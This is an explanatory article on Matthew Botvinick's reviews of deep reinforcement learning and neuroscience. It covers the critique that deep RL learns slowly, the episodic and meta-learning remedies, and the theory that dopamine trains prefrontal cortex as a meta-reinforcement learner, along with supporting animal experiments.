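# Matthew Botvinick's Reviews of Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Brain: "Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow" (2019) and "Deep Reinforcement Learning and Its Neuroscientific Implications" (2020)

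## The two reviews and the charge that deep reinforcement learning is too slow

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), the learner is a multi-layer neural network that must also learn how to represent the situations it meets. Deep RL programs have matched or beaten strong human players at backgammon, Atari video games and Go. The mathematics behind them grew out of research on animal conditioning, and one of its central quantities closely tracks the firing of certain brain cells. So psychologists and neuroscientists began to ask whether people learn in a similar way.

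Matthew Botvinick led two review articles on that subject while he was director of neuroscience research at DeepMind, the AI company in London. He had trained in medicine, earned a doctorate in psychology and cognitive neuroscience, and been a professor at Princeton. *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues, 2019) answers one objection, that deep RL needs far too much practice to serve as a model of human learning. It appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in May 2019, and its six authors include Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020), published in *Neuron* that August, has a wider aim. It introduces deep RL to neuroscientists, who had mostly used deep networks trained on tasks such as image classification, and proposes it as a general framework for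 studying how learning, representation and decision-making interact.

In the title of "Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow" (2019), "fast" and "slow" are speeds of learning. A person who works out a new game in five minutes learns faster than a network that needs weeks of play, however quickly either of them makes a move. The title echoes Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, but the review does not cite Kahneman, who contrasted quick, intuitive judgment with slow, deliberate reasoning.

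### The machinery behind both reviews

In an RL problem, the learner, or agent, is in some state, such as a position on a backgammon board. It takes an action, which leads to a new state and may bring a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, usually with later rewards counting for less. The agent has to try things out because it isn't told which action was right, whereas in supervised learning every training example comes with its correct answer.

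Good estimates of value make choosing easy, since the agent can take whichever action leads to the best prospects. Many algorithms learn those estimates from the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the value the agent had assigned to the state it just left, r is the reward it received on the way, and V(s′) is the value of the state it has reached. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent adds a small fraction of δ to V(s), which raises V(s) if things turned out better than expected (positive δ) and lowers it if they turned out worse (negative δ). Neuroscientists call δ the reward prediction error (RPE).

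For example, an animal might hear a tone at unpredictable moments and get a drop of juice, worth 1, shortly after each tone. Here γ is 0.9. At first the animal hasn't learned that the tone predicts juice, so V(tone) is 0 and the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the animal corrects its estimates by a tenth of the error each time, V(tone) rises to 0.1, the next drop of juice produces an error of 0.9, and over many trials V(tone) approaches 1. The animal then expects the juice, so the error when it comes is 1 − 1 = 0. The tone now produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, because the animal can't predict when it will come and the state before it has a value close to 0. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error at the moment the juice was due is 0 − 1 = −1.

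Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave much like this. They fire in a burst when food arrives unexpectedly. Once a cue reliably predicts the food, they burst at the cue and fire at their usual rate when the food comes. If the food fails to arrive, their firing drops. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague set out this correspondence, still the best-known link between RL and the brain, in *Science* in 1997. In the 2020 review, Botvinick and colleagues show such recordings next to the errors of a temporal-difference model under the same conditions and describe the two patterns as qualitatively identical.

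An agent can keep its values in a table if there are few states. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰, so an agent will almost never meet the same mid-game position twice and has to apply what it learned from one position to others like it. A neural network makes that possible. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by connection weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The weights store what the network has learned. Training usually works by gradient descent, in which an algorithm calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error and moves the weight a small step that way. In a recurrent network, some of the connections form loops, so activity left over from earlier inputs affects the response to the next one. Such a network can hold information for a while without any change in its weights.

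RL methods also differ in whether they plan. A model-free agent learns directly which actions bring reward, while a model-based agent learns what its actions lead to and uses that knowledge to look ahead. When a bridge closes, a model-based driver can work out a detour at once, but a model-free driver has to learn from repeated delays that the usual route is no longer a good choice.

### From backgammon to Atari

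Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon combined neural networks with temporal-difference learning in the early 1990s. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that estimated the likely result of a backgammon game from the board position. The program scored every legal move this way and played the best one for whichever side was moving. After each move, it adjusted its weights to bring the previous estimate closer to the new one. The reward r is 0 until the game ends, so with no discounting the error is the difference between two successive estimates. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the later estimate.

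The network began with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, against 50 or 60 in normal human play. After a few thousand games it had learned elementary tactics such as hitting the opponent's exposed pieces. Subtler ideas took tens of thousands of games. The best version that received only the raw board needed 200,000 games to reach a strong intermediate level. TD-Gammon was an early success of learning from scratch, but it owed part of its strength to human knowledge. It reached master level after Tesauro added hand-designed descriptions of the board to its input, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

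The same approach worked poorly in most other domains, where networks trained by RL tended to collapse or get stuck. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which the company first reported in 2013, overcame this problem. DQN took the pixels of an Atari screen as input and output a value for each joystick action, without planning or a model of the game. Earlier training had failed partly because successive moments of play are too similar to make good training data. DQN therefore stored its past experiences and trained on them again in random order, a technique called experience replay. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely when the designers switched replay off. DQN used the same design and settings for all 49 games, with separate training for each, and reached human level or better on 29 of them.

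### The objection

Critics pointed mainly to the amount of practice behind those scores. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016; published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2017) compared the practice times for Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping across moving ice floes. DQN trained on 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play. The professional games tester who served as the human benchmark had practiced for about two hours. The network had almost 500 times as much experience, and replay presented each frame about eight more times, but it achieved less than 10% of the tester's score.

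Frostbite was one of DQN's worst games because it requires planning several steps ahead. Improved versions soon reached 83% and then 96% of the tester's score, but they learned slowly. The 83% version scored below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play, and reached 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231 hours. By contrast, two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and beat the tester's average within 20 minutes of practice.

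Two people are a small sample, and both were cognitive scientists with a point to prove. For *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited 127 people online and gave each of them at least 15 minutes on one of four games they had never played. The researchers chose two of the games because an improved DQN eventually plays them better than people do. Players reached the professional tester's level within 15 minutes in three of the four games, and passed the network's 115-hour score within a few minutes in all four. The plots show each player's best score so far, whereas the tester's benchmark is an average. This makes the newcomers look somewhat better by comparison, but hardly enough to explain a gap of a hundred hours.

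Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, made the complaint about deep learning in general. People who are told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can immediately say whether they have one. Marcus argued that the deep learning of the time had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a definition and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples. He gave DeepMind's work on Atari and board games as an example. Language models can now learn abstractions from definitions. Marcus also doubted that the networks had learned what their scores suggested. When researchers at the company Vicarious trained a successor of DQN on the brick-breaking game Breakout and then changed the height of the paddle, the system failed.

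An obvious objection to all these comparisons is that people come to Frostbite with working eyes and decades of experience with objects, goals and other games, whereas DQN starts with almost nothing. A reviewer of an early draft raised this with Lake and colleagues, who agreed and took it as a restatement of their own point that people never start from scratch, so a model of human learning should not either. They wanted machines to have what they called start-up software, such as an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, and to learn by building causal models.

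Experiments can partly settle which prior knowledge helps people learn a game quickly. Tsividis and colleagues had 63 people play a version of Frostbite in which blurring made the birds, fish, crabs and clams unrecognizable. Their first-game scores averaged 417 points, against 356 for people with the normal screen, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading the instruction manual before playing raised the average to 1,848. Tsividis and colleagues concluded that knowing about fish or birds matters little, and that people rely on very general expectations about objects and quickly form a theory of how the game works. The result fits that conclusion, but the blurred version left the water, the ice floes and the igloo easy to recognize, and beginners most need to understand those.

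DeepMind's researchers had already answered Lake's group once. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) accepted that humanlike intelligence needs prior knowledge and rich internal models, but objected to building these in by hand. Lake and two co-authors had written a program in 2015 that learned new handwritten characters from one example, but it had the idea of pen strokes built in. Its designers knew to include that idea because of their own long experience, which the DeepMind paper called their "pretraining". The DeepMind researchers doubted that anyone could write down the equivalent knowledge for Japanese cuisine or ice skating, and preferred agents that acquire their own. They added that newer methods already needed less data than DQN. By this stage the two groups agreed that fast learning depends on what the learner already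 knows, and disagreed mainly about where that knowledge should come from.

### Two sources of slowness

Botvinick and colleagues begin the 2019 review by conceding that the critique holds for the first wave of deep RL systems, which they write needed "many orders of magnitude" more training data than human experts. That is a little overstated for Atari, where the critics' own figures put the training at about 460 times the tester's two hours, or some 3,700 times the 15 minutes that newcomers needed. The review then gives two reasons why the early systems were so slow.

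One reason deep reinforcement learning is slow is that gradient descent has to take small steps. A network uses the same weights to evaluate many situations, so changing them to correct its response to one situation alters its responses to others. Suppose a network playing Frostbite has learned to jump onto white ice floes, and then loses a life to a crab on one of them. A large correction would make that jump look bad, but also many jumps that were safe. Researchers call this overwriting of old learning by new learning catastrophic interference. Small steps avoid it and also help the network generalize, because no single episode can change the weights much. But they also mean that an agent can need many repetitions before its behavior changes much, even when one episode contains all the information about what went wrong.

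The other reason is weak inductive bias. An inductive bias is the set of assumptions a learner brings to a problem before seeing its data, and a strong one speeds up learning by leaving fewer hypotheses to consider. If each yes-or-no observation rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, a learner that starts with eight can find the right one in three observations, while a learner that starts with a million needs twenty. But the first learner will never find the right hypothesis if it is not among the eight.

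Statisticians describe the same bargain as the bias-variance trade-off. For a learner trained on a random sample of data, the expected squared error of its predictions splits into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias here is the error that remains when a learner's answers are averaged over many possible samples, because its assumptions keep it from the truth. Variance is how much its answer would change with a different sample, and noise is the part nobody could predict. A straight line fitted to ten points will barely move if you draw ten new ones, but it will always be wrong about a curve. A polynomial with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through every point, but it will change greatly from sample to sample. More data makes the polynomial more stable but doesn't correct the line's error. Strong assumptions therefore reduce the amount of data a learner needs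 if they are right, but they cause lasting errors if they are wrong.

A general-purpose neural network is like the polynomial. It has a huge number of adjustable weights and can fit almost any pattern, so it needs a lot of data to settle on the right one. DQN did have some built-in assumptions, since its convolutional layers apply the same filters all over the screen and so treat an object the same way wherever it appears. But nothing in its design favored the idea that objects persist or that the figure on the screen has a destination.

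The critics had concentrated on this second weakness, weak inductive bias, and start-up software is in effect a way to strengthen that bias. Small steps are a separate problem, because even a network with excellent assumptions would be slow to act on a new experience if it could use that experience only by making small changes to its weights. Botvinick and colleagues do not estimate how much of DQN's 924 hours each factor explains, but they match each with a remedy. Episodic RL addresses the small steps by using stored memories of similar situations instead of waiting for the weights to change. Meta-reinforcement learning addresses the weak inductive bias by training a network slowly on many related tasks, from which it acquires useful assumptions.

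## Two ways to learn faster: stored episodes and practice on many tasks

In episodic RL, the agent stores each state it visits, the action it took there and the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. To judge an action in a new state, it looks up the stored states in which it took that action and averages their reward sums, with more weight on the states that most resemble the new one:

value = sum of (similarity × stored reward) / sum of similarities

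Suppose two memories are relevant, one with a value of 10 and a similarity to the new state of 0.8, the other with a value of 0 and a similarity of 0.2. The estimated value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and the agent can act on it at once. An incremental learner that starts at 0 and corrects its estimate by a hundredth of the error reaches only 0.1 after one reward of 10, and would need about 160 such rewards to reach 8.

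### Episodic control on Atari

Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, tried a simple version on five Atari games. Their agent remembered only the highest total reward that had followed each action in each state. In a new state, it used a plain average of the remembered rewards from the 11 most similar states. Keeping only the best result lets an agent repeat a success after one try, but it would work poorly in a game of chance, because one lucky win would permanently raise the agent's estimate of a bad bet.

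Atari suited the rule, because the games had no chance events and began from one of only 30 starting positions. The agent returned to exactly the same states about 60% of the time in Q*bert and 10% in Frostbite. It also learned quickly to collect apples in a 3D world where fewer than 0.1% of states recurred, so it didn't depend entirely on exact repeats. It learned faster than DQN at first in all five Atari games, but conventional agents eventually overtook it in Q*bert and River Raid.

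The agent judged similarity roughly by comparing pixels, which works badly when the right action depends on a few pixels. *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network to turn each screen into a list of numbers, and treated two states as similar if their lists were close. Gradient descent slowly adjusted this network so that the lookups predicted rewards better, while the stored values could change quickly. The table shows median scores across 57 games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human benchmark.

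| Frames (hours of play) | DQN | DQN with prioritized replay | Model-free episodic control | Neural episodic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (4.6) | −0.7% | −2.4% | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| 10 million (46) | 15.7% | 22.4% | 45.4% | 54.6% |
| 40 million (185) | 52.7% | 89.0% | 61.9% | 83.3% |

The episodic agents were far ahead in the early hours, but by 185 hours both had been passed by a version of DQN that replays its most informative experiences more often. Memory may not fully explain the early lead. DQN's training capped every reward at 1, so a large reward counted no more than a small one, while the episodic agents learned from the real scores. Neural episodic control also added up rewards over 100 steps before using an estimate for later rewards. Pritzel and colleagues speculated that its speed came from a combination of the memory, this longer horizon and the learned representation.

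The late crossover fits an objection in *A Complementary Learning Systems Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) that agents of this kind use only their episodic estimates. They have no slowly learned values to compare with those estimates, so they can't switch to slow learning once it would do better.

### Learning to learn

Meta-learning has its origin in a 1949 experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow. He showed a monkey two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered a piece of food, and let it choose one. He repeated this for several rounds with the same pair before switching to a new pair. The objects' positions were shuffled between rounds, but the food stayed with the same object. The monkey had to guess in the first round with each new pair, but after practice with many pairs, it had learned how this sort of problem works and chose correctly from the second round on.

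In 2016, two groups found a way to get the same effect from a recurrent network. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, who worked with Botvinick at DeepMind, published *Learning to reinforcement learn*, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues, at Berkeley and OpenAI, published *RL²*. Both methods have two loops. In the outer loop, an ordinary RL algorithm slowly changes the network's weights over thousands of related tasks to raise the total reward the network collects in each. In the inner loop, the network works on a single task, receiving its last action and the resulting reward as inputs, and its activity carries that information forward from step to step.

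The right action differs from task to task, so the network can score well only by using the rewards it has received to infer which task it faces. The outer loop therefore favors weights that make the network's activity itself carry out a learning algorithm. Even when the researchers freeze the weights after training, the network still improves within each new task.

The standard test is the two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The player has to try both machines but shouldn't waste many pulls on the worse one. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 bandits with 100 pulls each, then froze its weights and tested it on new bandits. It lost less reward to bad pulls than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, and somewhat more than the Gittins index, the theoretical benchmark. These results average the best five of 100 runs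 with different training settings. When the researchers withheld the reward input, performance fell to chance.

Duan and colleagues found much the same on small problems. With five arms and 100 pulls, their network collected 78.7 rewards on average, compared with 78.3 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9 and the Gittins index collected 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to imitate that method's choices, so it could carry out the better strategy, but the outer loop had failed to find it.

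Through practice, the network can learn that a bandit's arms are linked. Suppose the two payout probabilities always add up to 1, and the left arm's probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After one win on the left, the best estimate for that arm is (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2) = 2/3, so the estimate for the right arm is 1/3, even though nobody has pulled it. If the arms were independent, the estimate for the right arm would stay at 1/2. When the arms are linked, each pull gives information about both, so a learner that knows about the link needs fewer pulls.

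Networks that Wang and colleagues trained on bandits with linked arms learned to exploit the link. They did better on such bandits than networks trained on independent arms, but worse on bandits with independent arms. Any inductive bias involves this trade-off, but here the networks acquired the bias from experience rather than from a designer.

The networks could also learn to give up immediate reward for information. In one task, one of ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. An eleventh arm gave at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which arm gave 5. A greedy player would avoid the eleventh arm, because its average reward was 0.55, compared with 1.4 for a random pick among the other ten. The trained network pulled it once and then chose the arm that gave 5 on each of the four remaining turns.

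In the simulation of Harlow's experiment, the network saw two photographs on a screen and chose one by moving its gaze to it. One photograph brought a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 1, for up to ten rounds. When tested with its weights frozen on photographs that had never appeared in training, the network chose correctly from the second round on, whether its first guess had been right or wrong. After 100,000 training episodes, only 43% of the runs with the better of two designs had reached this level, and 26% of the runs with the other.

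### Why the result resembles Bayesian inference

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why meta-training pushes a network toward the answers a Bayesian learner would give, even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into it.

Their example is a network that predicts coin tosses. Each training sequence comes from a new coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After two heads and one tail, Bayes' rule puts the chance of another head at (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 3/5. The network doesn't know the rule. But of all the training sequences that begin with two heads and a tail, three in five continue with a head. Training penalizes the network by −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the toss that actually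 came next, and this penalty is lowest on average when q matches the real frequency. The best possible network therefore outputs 3/5. In general, it outputs

P(next | past) = Σ P(next | θ) P(θ | past)

where θ stands for a hypothesis, here the coin's bias. The formula averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by how probable each one is after the evidence so far. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on this task and found that its internal states formed nearly the same pattern as a running count of heads and tails. A head followed by a tail led to about the same state as a tail followed by a head, as it should.

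When tasks involve rewards, the ideal policy is the one that earns the most on average over the training tasks, including what it gains by exploring. This policy is very hard to calculate except in special cases, so it is useful to train a network to approximate it. In *Meta-learned models of cognition* (2024), Binz, Dasgupta, Botvinick and colleagues gave psychologists a simpler version of the proof and set out its conditions. The network must be large enough to represent the ideal solution, and training must find that solution. They knew of no theorem guaranteeing that training will find it, though in practice such networks often come close. Training fell short on the 50-armed bandit, for example. The proof also covers only tasks like those in training, so a network trained on short sequences may go wrong on longer ones.

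### Remembering old solutions

An ordinary meta-RL agent clears its activity at the end of each task, so it forgets what it learned about that task. If it meets the same bandit again, it has to explore from scratch. Ritter, Wang and colleagues fixed this in *Been There, Done That* (2018) by adding an episodic memory. At the end of a task, their agent stores its pattern of activity together with a cue that identifies the task. When it meets a similar cue, it retrieves the pattern and adds it to its current activity through a learned gate that controls how much of it gets in.

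One of their tests used bandits with ten arms, where one arm paid out 90% of the time and the others 10%. Each bandit was identified by a handwritten character, drawn differently each time the agent saw it. The agent did about as well as standard bandit algorithms on its first encounter with a bandit, and its losses shrank with every return visit even though its weights were frozen. In another test, the agent had to find a hidden goal in a grid of 16 squares. It searched on its first visit and took one of the shortest paths on its second. Recognition was fairly easy in these tests because every task came with a cue and had a clear beginning and end, which Ritter and colleagues noted is rarely true of real situations.

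### Slow learning behind fast learning

Botvinick and colleagues drew the main thesis of the 2019 review from these methods: "where fast learning occurs, it necessarily relies on slow learning." Slow weight changes give the network its assumptions about the tasks in meta-RL, and teach it which states count as similar in neural episodic control. Similarly, a person who quickly learns to use a new smartphone relies on years of experience with other devices.

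The word "necessarily" is too strong if it refers to learning by the agent itself. The 2016 episodic agent worked well with a random, untrained formula for compressing the screen. It learned nothing slowly, yet its median score was 12.8% after 4.6 hours, when DQN was no better than random play. Its designers had supplied the useful assumption that similar states call for similar actions.

Botvinick and colleagues account for this case by extending the thesis to evolution. In animals, natural selection takes the place of the designer. It slowly shapes the brain's wiring and learning rules, which guide what an animal learns over its lifetime, and that learning helps the animal learn the next task faster. They infer that evolution should produce a learner that exploits the regularities of its ancestors' environments rather than a general-purpose one.

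Part of this thesis has mathematical support. Binz and colleagues point out that no learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a fast learner must have assumptions that suit its particular problems. This doesn't show that the assumptions came from slow learning. If evolution and engineering both count as slow learning, almost any source would qualify, and it becomes hard to imagine an observation that could refute the thesis. The thesis is more useful as a research question about which assumptions an animal inherits and which it acquires. Counting evolution as slow learning also narrows the gap with Lake's group, whose "start-up software" could be partly inborn.

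### How well the reply answers the critics

Meta-RL mostly moves the need for data to an earlier stage. The network that could handle a new bandit within 100 pulls had already made two million pulls. People also bring earlier experience to a new task. A 20-year-old has been awake for more than 100,000 hours, over 100 times as long as DQN played each game. A fair comparison between a person and a network has to count earlier experience for both or for neither.

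The difference between the new task and the old ones matters more. The networks practiced on bandits and then faced more bandits, or practiced on pairs of photographs and then faced new pairs. People who play Frostbite for the first time have not practiced on many variants of it. The 2019 review therefore had good evidence that deep RL can produce fast learners, but little that it can produce learners as flexible as people. On Atari, neural episodic control reached 16.7% of the human benchmark after 4.6 hours, while newcomers in the study by Tsividis and colleagues matched the professional tester in most games after 15 minutes. The review claims only to go "some distance" toward defending deep RL as a model of human learning, and it lists as an open question whether the methods it describes can scale to the rich tasks people handle.

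Deep RL has since become much faster at learning Atari games. The usual test, Atari 100K, gives an agent 100,000 actions, or about 1.85 hours of play, in each of 26 games. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, compared two descendants of DQN on this test. They scored each agent by averaging the middle half of all its results, with 1 as human level. On a reduced computing budget, an agent called BBF reached 0.84, and their own version, which averages the estimates of five such networks, reached 0.96. BBF had already achieved superhuman scores in 2023.

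Neither episodic lookup nor meta-learning produced these gains. BBF has a much larger network than DQN and partly resets it at intervals to prevent overfitting. It also learns to predict its own future representations of the game, so it can learn even when no reward arrives. In this comparison, it made two weight updates per action, while DQN made one every four actions. Each update is still small, but BBF makes eight times as many from the same amount of play. Averaging five networks then reduces the variance of the estimates. The agents store past play only for experience replay and don't consult it when they choose an action.

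Planning with a learned model has also worked well. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) lists EfficientZero V2 as the best agent on Atari 100K at the time. EfficientZero V2 learns how the game responds to its actions and searches through possible continuations before each move. This is closer to what Lake and colleagues had asked for, although its model is learned and contains no built-in physics.

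An agent that averages near human level can still be far better than humans at some games and far worse at others. *NASDAQ* (2026), named after the agent it introduces, reports scores of 75 in Boxing and 1,183 in Alien after the same two hours of play. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives human reference scores of 12.1 and 7,127.7. The agent's Boxing score is therefore about six times the human's, but in Alien it has covered only 14% of the distance from random play to human level. The set of 26 games also excludes those that need long memory or difficult exploration. For ten challenging games, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) still trains its agents on 200 million frames each, as many as DQN used.

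Meta-learning has had more influence where an agent must cope with a stream of unfamiliar tasks. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this work from the two-loop method of 2016 to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which practiced on a huge variety of generated tasks in a simulated 3D world so that it could adapt quickly to new ones. Large language models work in a related way. Their developers train them to predict text, using the same penalty as in the coin example, and the trained models can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt without changing their weights.

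## Meta-reinforcement learning as a theory of the brain, and the dispute over what it shows

Botvinick's group also based a theory of the brain on the two-loop method of 2016. On the standard account of reward learning, a burst of dopamine strengthens the synapses (the connections between neurons) that led to a rewarded action, mainly in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Two sets of findings fit this account badly. First, the prefrontal cortex (PFC), the front part of the cortex, which is involved in planning, working memory and flexible choice, seems to carry out reinforcement learning of its own. Its neurons track recent choices and rewards and the current value of each option. Second, the dopamine signal reflects knowledge of how a task works, which simple trial and error shouldn't provide.

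In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and five colleagues proposed that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex (PFC) to learn by itself. They made three assumptions, each with some earlier support. First, the PFC forms a recurrent network with the striatum and other connected regions that receives information about recent actions and rewards. Second, dopamine carries the reward prediction error and slowly adjusts the network's synapses by model-free reinforcement learning. Third, animals face a series of related tasks. If these assumptions hold, the brain should do what the artificial networks did, with dopamine driving the outer loop and PFC activity carrying out the inner loop. An animal could then adapt to a new task within a few trials with little change to its synapses.

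### What the simulations reproduced

Wang and colleagues ran six simulations of published experiments. Each time they trained a recurrent network by model-free RL, froze its weights and compared it with the animals or people. They looked for the same broad patterns and did not tune the network to fit the data.

In one of the original experiments, monkeys looked at one of two targets to get juice, and the chance of juice at each target changed from time to time. Neurons in the PFC encoded the monkey's last choice, whether that choice was rewarded, and the current value of the options. Units in the trained network encoded the same things. The network also divided its choices between the targets roughly in proportion to the rewards each had given, as the monkeys did.

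Another simulation showed that the inner loop can learn quite differently from the outer loop. When the odds in a gambling task keep changing, people rely more on recent outcomes than when the odds are stable. The network did this too, and about 37% of its units tracked how changeable the odds were. Its learning rate within the task was orders of magnitude higher than 0.00005, the rate the researchers had set for adjusting its connection weights.

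A third simulation may explain why the dopamine signal reflects knowledge of a task's structure. It modeled an experiment in which a monkey had to look at a target that appeared on the left or right of a display. Only one of the two targets gave juice at any time, and they sometimes swapped roles. After a monkey discovered a swap at one target, its dopamine neurons responded differently the next time the other target appeared, before the monkey had found out whether that target now gave juice. The model's RPE changed in the same way, because it was computed using state values from the recurrent network, which had learned that the two targets always change together. The match wasn't exact, because the monkeys' dopamine neurons responded less strongly to changes the monkeys had inferred than to changes they had experienced.

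### The two-step task

Psychologists use the two-step task to distinguish model-free from model-based learning. The player chooses between actions A and B. Action A usually leads to state 1 and B usually leads to state 2, but sometimes each leads to the other state. Each state gives a reward with a probability that changes from time to time.

Suppose a player chooses A, lands in state 2 by an unusual transition and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A was followed by a reward. A model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B, because B is the better way to get back to state 2. If the usual transition happens 80% of the time, and state 2 now pays out 80% of the time and state 1 only 20%, the chances of winning are:

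A: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

B: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

People and rats typically show the model-based pattern. All eight networks that Wang and colleagues trained did too, even though the training algorithm was model-free. In the one network whose RPEs they analyzed, a model-based algorithm's predictions explained 89% of the variation, while a model-free algorithm's explained almost none. Brain scans of people doing the task had already shown signs of model-based RPEs in the striatum. Wang and colleagues suggested that the brain's capacity for model-based behavior might come from model-free training by dopamine.

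The theory leaves open how information about rewards reaches the PFC. In the basic model, the reward itself is an input, and in an animal this input could be the taste of juice. Wang and colleagues also tried a version in which the RPE was the input, so that dopamine both changed synapses and carried information about rewards to the PFC. This version reproduced an experiment in which animals chose a lever less often if dopamine was blocked at the moment the lever delivered food. The network's weights were frozen, so the artificial dopamine signal changed the network's choices only by changing its activity.

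In DeepMind's announcement of the paper, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) took the frozen-weight results to show that dopamine conveys information about the rules of a task. This goes beyond the results, which show that a network can learn through its activity. The idea that dopamine supplies the information is a separate assumption.

All six simulations reproduced existing findings, and not every network succeeded. The learning curve that matched Harlow's monkeys, for instance, averages only the 14 of 50 networks that reached top performance. The paper also made testable predictions. If dopamine trains the PFC, disrupting dopamine signals while an animal first learns a task should keep model-based behavior from developing. Inactivating the PFC should remove the model-based part of the dopamine signal.

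### Evidence that slow plasticity shapes fast activity

The theory claims that slow changes in synapses create a circuit that can learn quickly through its activity. It also claims that dopamine directs those slow changes, but the first claim could be true without this one.

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested the first claim in mice. A mouse licked a spout on its left or right to get water. One side gave water more often, and the odds changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over many daily sessions, the mice got better at following the changes.

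The researchers tested whether this improvement depended on strengthening synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), a region of the PFC. They gave five mice a protein that, under blue light, blocks an enzyme that synapses need in order to strengthen. The light came on for three seconds after every choice throughout 30 sessions. These mice did as well as five control mice for the first five sessions, then fell behind. The same treatment made no detectable difference in five other mice that were already experts.

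Silencing the OFC's activity did impair expert mice. On the trials when the researchers silenced it, about 13% of the total, the mice largely ignored which side had recently given a reward. Their use of past rewards mostly recovered on the following trials.

As the theory predicts, learning to follow the odds therefore relied on changes in OFC synapses, and following them relied on OFC activity. The evidence from expert mice is weaker, since a small effect could easily go unnoticed in five animals and the treatment leaves some forms of plasticity intact. Blocking plasticity in the OFC delayed learning but did not prevent it, so synapses elsewhere probably contribute.

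Hattori and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the same task. Once a reward was available at a spout, it stayed there until it was collected, so the longer a side went unchosen, the more likely it was to hold a reward. The networks learned to exploit this by switching sides, but the mice did not.

Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, followed the change in fast learning as it happened. Four rats had learned to find food in a maze with three patches, each with two food ports. The researchers then changed the rule so that going back and forth within a patch made food there less and less likely, and moving to another patch restored the odds. Within a week the rats would leave the best patch for a single visit elsewhere and then return, even if they had found food on that visit.

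The researchers recorded 70 to 500 neurons a day in the medial PFC and used their activity to estimate how attractive it was for the rat to leave its current patch. On the first day with the new rule, finding food in a patch lowered the estimate. By days five to seven, the estimate rose even after the rat found food, consistent with the rat expecting the patch to run out. In three of the four rats, the estimate also came to drop more sharply when the rat re-entered a replenished patch, before it knew whether it would find food there.

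The rats' PFC activity had thus come to reflect the rule as well as recent rewards. This fits the idea that slow plasticity reshaped the activity, but Sun and colleagues did not test that directly because they did not examine synapses.

Other work compares the behavior and activity of meta-trained networks with existing or new data from people and monkeys. For *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* (2025), Lan, Hunt and Summerfield ran three experiments with 401 people, who had to find a goal on an unfamiliar 8 × 8 grid after seeing the positions of a few landmarks. At each step, people could pick a direction or a neighboring object to move to. In the first experiment's open grids, they picked a direction on 73.8% of steps and tended to switch to objects near landmarks and the goal. Twenty networks trained on the same kind of task learned a very similar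 strategy and picked a direction on 73.2% of steps.

The networks had learned only from rewards for reaching the goal efficiently, so the match suggests that people's mixture of strategies works well for this task. It doesn't show that people learned that mixture the same way.

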